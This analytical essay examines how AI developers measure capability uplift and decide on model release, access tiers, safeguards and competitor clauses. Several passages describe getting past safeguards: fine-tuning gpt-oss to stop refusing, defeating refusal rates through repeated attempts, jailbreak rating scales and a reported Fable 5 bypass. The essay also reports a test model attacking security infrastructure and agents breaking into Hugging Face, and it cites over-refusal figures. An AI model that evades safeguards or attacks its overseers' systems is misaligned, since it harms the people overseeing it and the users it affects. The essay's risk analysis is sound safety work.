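OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists on practical questions in their own fields. But in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial recalls that it was unclear how much this ability would help a novice in a laboratory.

Forecasters expected models to help a good deal. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with outstanding forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecast was that 27% of people with models would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without. Both figures were much too high, and the predicted gap of 15 points did not appear.

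This is partly because experts write test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a bad answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* suggests that existing benchmarks may also miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments, because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers.

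Hands-on skill is another obstacle. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it. In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

But hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on technique and on judging cells by eye. People struggled more with a cloning task that began with planning they could do on a computer. They had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and decide how to join them.

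*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this task using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the earlier count.

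If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right approach may also have been better at laboratory work. To estimate uplift, we would also need to know how often the people without models made the same mistakes. But the reanalysis gives good reason to think that bad advice caused many of the failures, and advice can improve much faster than people's manual skills.

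Scoring adds to the disagreement because a written test usually gives credit for each right answer, while an experiment can fail because of one mistake. Suppose a procedure has three independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance of getting each one right. If a model raises the chance for the planning step to 60% and doesn't change the other two, the novice's chance of finishing rises from 6.4% to only 9.6%. A test of planning would show a gain of 20 percentage points, while a laboratory trial would show a gain of about three.

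These explanations suggest that a company should not use a written result as its estimate of s, the share of people able to cause the harm. The result can still show whether a model removes one obstacle.

### What a null result can exclude

A trial has a null result when it finds no statistically significant difference. Because a trial can miss a real effect, mid-2025 models may have added something despite Active Site's null result.

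A standard calculation from the trial's counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 percentage points worse with a model to about 7 points better. The 15-point gain that forecasters expected is well outside this range. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

The sample biology threshold's limit of five percentage points falls inside the range. The researchers' pooled estimate is even less reassuring, because at its upper end a model would make people 2.35 times as likely to finish the core sequence, raising a success rate of 6.6% to more than 15%. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it does not rule out one that this threshold would treat as too dangerous.

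The main problem was that so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. The researchers calculate that, at that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a success rate of about 12% with models. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

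Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 11.6% with that probability would take about 1,400 participants, roughly nine times as many as Active Site had. Few developers could run a laboratory trial of that size before each release. Smaller trials would be more informative if they ran longer, used tasks that more people can finish, or measured partial progress.

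They also recommend equivalence tests. Before the trial, the developer states the largest increase it would accept. It can claim the model is below that limit only if the data make any larger increase implausible. This prevents the developer from using an inconclusive trial to support the claim, which is also the purpose of the sample threshold's last sentence.

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further, arguing that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because people vary so much in aptitude and motivation. They would prefer detailed records of where people get stuck and how they use the model. The reanalysis of the cloning task shows that such records are valuable, but a company can't tell from them alone whether the model raised the success rate by one percentage point or by ten. It needs some estimate of the increase to apply a threshold that specifies an amount.

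Even a precise null result from a large trial applies only to the people, conditions and models tested. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a completion bonus, and didn't let them study at home, post on forums or message anyone for help. A determined attacker could do all three and keep going for longer than the trial's eight weeks. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to work in secret.

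It isn't obvious how these conditions affect uplift, as opposed to the overall success rate. More time might increase uplift, since people with models had progressed further through many of the steps when the trial ended. Human help might reduce it, because an expert on a forum can answer some of the same questions as a model. A future trial could give one group every resource a real attacker would have, and give the control group everything except the model.

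Skill with models could also affect how much they help. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training before the researchers assigned them to groups, but 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for the model to analyse. An attacker who had used models every day for years might get much more from them. The evidence for this is mixed. AISI reports that novices in its internal laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they used the model more, although people whose experiments are going well may have more to ask about. In Active Site's trial, participants who used models more did no better at cell culture.

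The age of the models may be the most serious limitation. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the seventh of the eight weeks, and the results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with novices and 2026 models, so we don't know how much of the improvement would carry over to laboratory work.

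Vaccaro and colleagues propose to fill such gaps by predicting uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would use past trials to learn how scores relate to uplift, then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeded a limit. This could work for written tasks, where trials are fairly cheap. For laboratory work, one large trial and a ten-person pilot are far too few to fit a reliable formula, and the large trial showed how misleading high benchmark scores can be.

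### Measuring uplift for experts

A company also needs to know what a model adds for experts, because they may get dangerous help before novices do. There seems to be no published controlled laboratory trial of this, so the evidence comes from written work.

Anthropic has reported trials with PhD-level biologists. In 2025, those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with newer models, biologists with a model averaged 64% on planning tasks, compared with 37% for the control group, but none of the plans was fully viable. These are large gains in the quality of plans, but as with novices, they don't show how many more people would succeed in a laboratory.

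Experts may gain more than novices from current models. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best agent met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An expert could often supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't. However, this was a company's own test of 20 tasks with no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift.

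Trials with experts are hard to run because experts are few, their time is expensive, and their abilities vary greatly. A framework may count both a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years in virology as experts, while people with no laboratory experience start from roughly the same point. In a small trial, chance can put the most capable people in one group.

Suppose four experts would take 10, 20, 50 and 60 hours to do a task without a model, and a model cuts everyone's time by a fifth. If the two fastest are assigned to the control group, that group averages 15 hours. The two slowest take 40 and 48 hours with the model, an average of 44. Experts appear to take almost three times as long with the model, even though it speeds up each of them. Randomly assigning two of the four to each group produces this split one time in six.

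A crossover design avoids the problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Everyone does one task with the model and a different task of similar difficulty without it. Researchers randomly choose who has the model first and which task goes with it, so that practice and small differences in difficulty don't favour the model. In the example, every expert would show a time saving of about a fifth, whatever their usual speed.

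The design also needs fewer people. For the same precision,

people needed in a crossover = people needed in an ordinary two-group trial × (1 − r) / 2

where r is the correlation between an expert's results on the two tasks, and the results vary equally widely with and without the model. If r is 0.8, meaning that people who are fast on one task are usually fast on the other, ten experts give as much precision as 100 in an ordinary trial. If r is zero, the crossover still halves the number, because each person supplies two results.

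The drawback is that an expert who has the model first may learn a technique from it and later use it without the model. This improves the control results and makes the uplift look smaller. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks for the two halves that need different knowledge. They can also check whether people who start with the model do unusually well in the second half, though this check will be weak with few participants.

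Deciding what to measure is also harder. Nearly all virologists may be able to complete a routine task without help, so their success rate can't rise much. A model that halves the time they need would still matter, because an attacker could try twice as often. For experienced people, a trial should therefore record speed, cost and quality as well as success. The added measures give some indication of two terms in the formula for expected harm: t, the number of attempts, and d, the damage per success.

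To find out whether a model enables experts to do something new, researchers need tasks just beyond what the participants can already do. For world-class specialists, such a task may be too dangerous to set, or its results too dangerous to publish. Partly trained scientists are easier to find safe tasks for, and there are more of them to recruit.

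## Deciding on release and access

After measuring what a model adds, a developer still has to decide whether to keep it internal, serve a few chosen organisations, offer it to the public with filters, or publish the weights. The danger depends partly on that choice. A model that would be dangerous if everyone had access may be fairly safe if only fifty software companies do. Capability thresholds miss this difference because they describe only the model. People who count newly enabled actors and people who worry more about experts and states both tend to treat danger as a property of the model, so the objection applies to both.

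If the objection is right, the marginal risk that matters is the difference in risk between an action and the next best one. Experts' existing ability to do something doesn't by itself justify fully releasing a model that helps with it, because a more limited release might bring most of the benefits at less risk. A limited release may also be an option for a model that could enable millions of people, if those people don't get access to it.

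### Comparing actions

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The table gives invented figures for the expected harm per year from each action, relative to a world without the model.

| Action | Harm added through attacks and accidents | Harm prevented by defenders | Net change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | 2 | 0 | +2 |
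| Serve vetted defenders only | 5 | 30 | −25 |
| Also serve the public, with filters | 15 | 38 | −23 |
| Serve everyone without filters | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Publish the weights | 150 | 65 | +85 |

Even the first option adds a little risk, because someone might steal the weights or the model might cause an accident during testing.

Compared with keeping the model internal, a filtered public release lowers expected harm by 25 units, and serving only vetted defenders lowers it by 27. Extending access from vetted defenders to the public adds 10 units of harm and prevents 8. A company that compares the public release only with internal use would miss this difference. It might still choose the public release, since the table leaves out ordinary benefits such as faster programming and medical research. It would then have to argue that those benefits are worth 2 extra units of harm, and couldn't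 justify the release by its help to defenders.

Because the figures count only added harm, the company can't subtract anything further by pointing out that experts could already attack.

### Mythos Preview for selected defenders

Anthropic decided in 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". The company said its scaling policy did not require this, so the decision came from a judgement about who should have the model.

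According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure, and that the project would give defenders a "head start".

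The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how quickly defenders use it. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that open models stay about six months behind closed ones. Suppose defenders find 3,000 serious flaws and fix 300 a month. After six months, 1,200 remain unfixed, and any attacker with a comparable model could exploit them. At 600 a month, defenders would finish in five months. At the slower rate, giving more people access to find flaws would help less than giving the same organisations more engineers to fix them.

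A selective release also protects people unevenly. A fix in Linux helps everyone who installs it, but a hospital that runs its own neglected software gets nothing from the launch partners' work, and attackers can target the hospital instead. This is a reason to give more defenders access over time, which a developer can do with a hosted model.

Anthropic planned to offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its plan to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

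### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, are the same model under different safeguards, so they show more clearly the difference between a model and the decision to release it. Anthropic offered Fable 5 for general use and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. A capability test on the model without safeguards would give the same result for both, but the two releases could enable very different numbers of people.

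Fable 5 passes risky cyber and chemistry requests, as well as biology ones, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. When the handover works, the user gets only what Opus 4.8 would have given them, so for those requests Fable 5 adds almost no risk beyond that of Opus 4.8.

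The exemptions can also differ by field. VKTR, a technology news site, reported that the planned version for vetted biomedical researchers would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. A virologist's work may require help with viruses, but it doesn't require breaking into networks. Lifting only the safeguards that get in the way of a user's work keeps most of the benefit of vetted access and limits the damage if the vetting fails.

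Anthropic decides which cyber requests Fable 5 should block partly by comparing what attackers and defenders gain. Anthropic sorts them into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as making ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and the filters should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits, are also part of a security professional's daily work. Anthropic blocks them until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".
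- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, tend to help defence. Anthropic wants to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction to be safe.
- **Benign uses**, such as installing patches, should go through, though the filters sometimes block them by mistake.

Anthropic uses marginal risk to decide which requests to find software flaws Fable 5's filter should block. It considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix flaws that many widely available models can also find, but wants the filter to block the request if only Fable 5 can find the flaw. The company notes that the security community has long held that defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly. That view assumes the finder is willing to disclose the flaw, which is why the policy is stricter when an attacker would have no other way of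 finding it.

The safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average is a poor measure of the burden on defenders, because most people never ask about exploits, while a professional who tests clients' systems might trigger the filters every day. For someone who needs the blocked functions, the choice between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 matters more than one would expect from the average. According to TechSpot, Anthropic argued that blocking too much was the only way to justify a wider release at that stage.

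### How much a bypass restores

Safeguards reduce the number of newly enabled actors only if people can't get round them. As a rough approximation:

newly enabled with safeguards = newly enabled without safeguards × share who get past them

This estimate assumes that people who get past the safeguards receive all the help they need and that everyone else receives none. If a model would enable a million people without safeguards, and 1% of them can get past the safeguards, the release enables 10,000. If someone publishes an easy bypass and the share rises to 50%, the release enables 500,000 until the developer blocks it.

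The share varies widely between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* tested four models and found that the cost of breaking their safeguards differed more than a hundredfold. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

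But a bypass can also be nearly harmless, and soon after Fable 5's launch there was a dispute over whether one was. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that Amazon found a way around the safeguards, the US government restricted exports of Fable and Mythos, and Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks. Less capable models, including one with open weights, could find the same software flaws that the bypass had exposed. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor.

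The comparison with other models is convincing for those flaws, but it doesn't show what else the bypass could get the model to do. If the same method worked on requests that only Fable 5 could fulfil, the bypass would be serious even though the first examples were not. An assessment of a bypass therefore has to cover both what it has produced and how widely it works.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft scale for such assessments. A "jailbreak" is a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. The draft covers cyberattacks and gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

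| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continued guidance from a highly knowledgeable person | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
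| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The draft combines them into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for that rating. For example, criminals can already pay a black-market service to flood a website with traffic until it fails. A bypass that gets a model to do the same thing has a capability gain of zero, however easy it is to use. The score rises if the model makes the attack better than anything criminals could buy.

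In terms of the approximation above, the two likelihood scores indicate how many people get past the safeguards, and the two severity scores indicate how much of the model's ability they recover. The scale can't provide the actual numbers. For example, a three for ease of deployment means that novices could use the bypass, but it doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have been unable to attack.

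Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July that specifies how expertise affects the scores. Its capability gain score depends on whether the output helps cybersecurity experts or only novices, and is highest if the bypass significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. The ease score depends instead on how skilled the user must be at working with language models. A bypass can therefore score highly because it helps professional hackers, even if it enables no new actors.

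Both scales use a moving baseline. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same bypass today would have zero capability gain, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which bypass to fix first, but not for tracking total risk.

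The Frontier Model Forum is taking comments on its draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then. A developer should still use ordinary security procedures to deal with a bypass that scores zero.

### Astra and the limits of vetting

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra shows what a developer can do after a model crosses its highest threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI would release the model soon but limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for defensive work.

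In the expert-led tests behind its Critical rating, Astra turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. It also found and combined flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

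Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attackers who would succeed also depends on how many times they try and how many answers they need. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tries ten times has a 59% chance of getting at least one. With the earlier model, that chance would be over 99%. But an attacker who needs ten different answers, and gets one attempt at each, will almost never obtain them all.

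Real attackers fall between these cases. They can learn from refusals, so their attempts aren't independent, but OpenAI can notice repeated attempts and restrict the account. OpenAI says it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A refusal rate is therefore useful for comparing two models on the same tests, but it is a poor estimate of how many people a release enables. To estimate that, evaluators would need to have people of different skill levels attempt whole tasks with all the safeguards in place.

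OpenAI also had to consider the risk of Astra acting without permission. It built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of trials without production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI nevertheless added monitors that can stop an agent during a task. These can interrupt legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity, so guarding against accidents also burdens users who pose no threat.

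Keeping such a model internal would not have avoided this risk. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters that used frontier models and could execute code or reach the internet. A developer that says it has "withheld" a model should still explain what the model can do inside the company.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A company that earns money from wider access has an incentive to overestimate how much that access helps defenders, even if the help is real. A reviewer should ask how many flaws the customers fixed, because the number of customers measures only how far access has spread.

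Giving access to more vetted users also creates more ways for it to leak. OpenAI had earlier expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog, an AI news site. Suppose each participant has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing their access or losing control of it. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is then about 5% with 50 participants and more than 99% with 5,000.

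The larger programme may still be worthwhile, because a developer can detect a compromised account and close it. The damage depends on how long that takes and what the account can do in the meantime. Smaller programmes carry this risk too. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch.

Theft of the weights is much worse, because the developer can't revoke the copy. If an unprotected model would add 100 units of harm and there is a 2% chance of theft each year, theft adds two units a year to the expected harm. Most of this risk exists whether or not the company serves anyone, so it is a stronger reason not to train or store the model than not to release it to vetted users. Serving customers can still increase the risk by putting the weights on more systems, each of which needs protection. Anthropic offered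 Mythos Preview through three other companies' clouds as well as its own service.

### Publishing the weights of gpt-oss

When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it had to assume from the start that users would remove the safeguards. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the High level for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

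To answer the first question, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) simulated an attack in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

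The biology training helped a good deal, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained version still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On tests run with SecureBio, the two models performed about equally. In cybersecurity, training made little difference, and none of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

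For the second question, the researchers compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). On most biology tests, at least one of these models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. The researchers didn't give the other models the same adversarial training, so the comparison probably underestimates what attackers could already do with them. This makes the trained gpt-oss's small advantage more reassuring.

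On one set of questions, however, about why a laboratory procedure had failed, both the original and the trained gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models. Biologists with PhDs based these questions on procedures they had used that weren't available online. Many novices in Active Site's laboratory trial got stuck on practical problems, so an advantage in troubleshooting might matter more than an equal score on a test of knowledge. But OpenAI's study included no novices, so it can't show whether the advantage would help a novice finish an experiment.

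The researchers say they gave extra weight to marginal risk because a developer can do so little after releasing weights. But irreversibility is also a reason to worry about absolute risk, since the developer can't withdraw the weights if the estimate proves wrong. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of adding 100 units of harm a year. If the developer hosts it and withdraws it after six months, the expected harm is 5 units. If people go on using published weights for five years, it is 50. An open release should therefore require much stronger evidence than a hosted release of the same model.

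Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering absolute risk, because small increases in risk from successive open releases can add up. They acknowledge that better training data or more elaborate tools might elicit more capability from gpt-oss than they did. A developer should leave a margin below its threshold for such improvements, because attackers will have the weights for years.

OpenAI's imagined attacker was an expert, but novices can benefit from an expert's work. Casper says that removing an open model's safeguards or sharpening its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. He also says that users commonly upload the altered versions, and counts about 15,000 of them on Hugging Face. Once a skilled person shares an altered model, everyone else only has to download it. The number of novices an open release newly enables can therefore depend on what the most capable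 user is willing to publish.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release could in principle give protection that survives this kind of tampering. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biological datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model without the same reduction. This filtering doesn't seem to have lowered gpt-oss's abilities much, although more thorough filtering might.

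Open release has lasting benefits too. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential code to another company, and the developer can't withdraw it later. This is a good reason to publish models that add little danger. For a dangerous model, the developer should first ask how many of those defenders a hosted service could help.

### Matching access to uplift

Based on these considerations, the following table gives a starting point for decisions. It sorts models by how much each would help novices and experts if it had no safeguards. "High" for a group means that giving that group unrestricted access would add an unacceptable amount of expected harm. If the evidence can't rule this out, the developer should treat the uplift as high.

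How a developer should vet users depends on who gains dangerous ability from the model. When only novices do, checking that users have relevant training removes much of the risk, because the model adds little to what trained people could already do. When the model mainly helps experts, the same check admits the people whose misuse is the main concern. Seiichi Endo, the virologist in Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme, would have passed a test of qualifications. With a model that helps experts, the developer therefore also needs to check the user's project and institution, and monitor what users do.

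A public filter against novices has to cover many basic requests, and the developer has to fix easy bypasses quickly. A filter against experts can be narrower, since it only needs to stop the advanced help that experts lack, but it must withstand more skilled attempts to break it.

A large benefit to defenders can justify more access within a row, such as admitting more organisations to a vetted programme. The table applies only if the developer has separately contained any risk from the model acting on its own. A competitor's weaker safeguards may raise further questions.

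| Novice uplift | Expert uplift | Access through the developer's service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | General access with ordinary monitoring | Reasonable if uplift stays low after adversarial training, with a margin for later improvements |
| High | Low | Public access with broad filters; fuller access for people with verified training | No |
| Low | High | Public access with narrow, strong filters; fuller access for vetted projects; protection of the weights against states | No |
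| High | High | Full access for a small group of vetted defenders; public access only if the filters withstand skilled attackers; protection of the weights against states | No |

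## Deciding whether a competitor's weaker safeguards justify weaker ones

Several safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards on a dangerous model if a competitor releases a similar model with hardly any. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks they counted in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

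### What the clauses allow

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It applies when another developer has a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has arisen.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
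3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations but said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, so the clause may still change.

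Anthropic's exception was much narrower at first. The table compares its wording with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses, using the excerpts that Williams and colleagues collected.

| Policy | What allows weaker safeguards | What the company must do in return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult government authorities |
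| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Meet the four conditions above |
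| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Nothing stated in the clause |

In version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. This makes a competitor clause less necessary, because Anthropic breaks no promise if it leaves out a recommended safeguard when its competitors do. A reviewer should therefore check which safeguards are in each group, since Anthropic could move one from its commitments to its recommendations even if no competitor has released anything.

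Anthropic's 2025 clause covered a developer that was merely about to pass a threshold, and OpenAI's covers a model that another company has developed but not released. But attackers can't switch to an unreleased model, so its existence is no reason to relax safeguards against misuse.

### Why a company might relax its safeguards

Blocking a request, like withholding a model, achieves almost nothing if the attacker can get the same answer from another chatbot. Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that its contribution to the risk would be "small" in that case, and OpenAI makes a similar point about how much its safeguards can reduce risk.

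The safeguards still burden legitimate users. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten leading models on cybersecurity requests of varying danger, based partly on real software flaws. Five of the seven closed models refused every unsafe request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. A security team using one of these models could have half its safe requests refused while attackers use a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

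Companies may also fear losing business if they spend more time and money on safeguards than their competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that no framework gives this as a reason. They add that strict safeguards can help a company commercially by winning customers' trust and preparing it for future regulation.

How much harm the change would do depends mainly on how many of the blocked attackers would switch:

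additional people enabled = people the safeguards block × share who would not switch

If the safeguards block 90 would-be attackers and 95% of them would use the competitor's model instead, removing the safeguards enables four or five more people. If only 60% would switch, removing them enables 36. The argument for relaxing safeguards is sound when nearly everyone would switch, and a company that relies on it needs evidence that they would switch.

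### When attackers would not simply switch

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match an equally capable competitor's.

Using a competitor's weaker safeguards to justify weaker ones assumes, first, that attackers know about the competitor's model. They may not know which model is the most dangerous, and many will use a famous one even if an obscure one would help them more. Relaxing the famous model's safeguards then helps people who would never have found the obscure one.

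The second is that attackers can switch easily. Someone used to a chatbot may struggle to run an open-weight model, which can require powerful hardware and some technical skill. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but not all.

The third is that attackers gain nothing from using both models together, which they consider unlikely. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then building an exploit for it. The competitor's model succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, while the company's own model has the opposite strengths. If the steps are independent, either model alone completes the attack 16% of the time, but an attacker who uses each model for its stronger step succeeds 64% of the time. The two models would score the same on a test of whole attacks, even though adding the second unprotected model quadruples the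 attacker's chance of success.

The first two conditions fit experts and states better than novices. A professional hacker will probably know which model has the weakest safeguards and how to run it, but a beginner may not. Suppose a company's filters block ten experts and 1,000 novices, and 95% of the experts but only 60% of the novices would switch to a competitor's model. Removing the filters then enables an average of 0.5 experts and 400 novices. An expert's attack may do far more damage, so the company still needs to put these numbers into the formula for expected harm. But a competitor's model can make filters nearly useless against experts while they still stop many novices.

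Filters against novices burden legitimate users the most, so the company would benefit most from relaxing them, but they are also the hardest to justify relaxing.

### Judging a competitor's model

A company first has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Both are hard to judge from outside. Williams and colleagues note that a competitor's published results may be exaggerated or come from tests that don't allow a fair comparison. The competitor may also keep some of its safeguards secret. For example, a chatbot that answers a dangerous question may seem unprotected even if its developer is monitoring the user's account and preparing to close it.

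When a company can't tell whether a competitor's model has crossed a threshold, it should assume that the model is less capable and better protected than it looks, unless it has good evidence otherwise. Assuming that the model had crossed the threshold would give the company a reason to relax its own safeguards. The cautious assumption about a company's own model is the opposite. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it added the stronger safeguards anyway.

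Weaker safeguards also aren't justified just because both models have crossed the same threshold. One may be barely over the line for "High" and the other far above it, and an attacker who switches from the stronger model to the weaker one then loses a lot of help. The first condition in OpenAI's clause concerns the level the other model has reached, so the second, on overall risk, has to account for this difference.

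Vague standards for safeguards make the comparison even harder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse at the High level. If OpenAI can't say when its own safeguards are good enough, outsiders will struggle to check that they are better than a competitor's.

### Accidents and loss of control

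The argument about switching doesn't apply to unintended harm. A second helpful model may add little for an attacker, who needs only one, but accidents can happen with every model in use. If a chatbot makes some users' mental illness worse, a second chatbot with the same flaw will harm more people, many of whom never used the first. Williams and colleagues therefore expect the risk of unintended harm to grow with the number of people exposed.

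They expect the same of models that act outside human control. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, two such models have a combined chance of 1.99% and ten have a combined chance of 9.6%, assuming the risks are independent. The true figure could be lower if the models share a flaw, since they would then tend to fail in the same circumstances. It could be higher if escaped models exchange code or reinforce each other's harmful behaviour.

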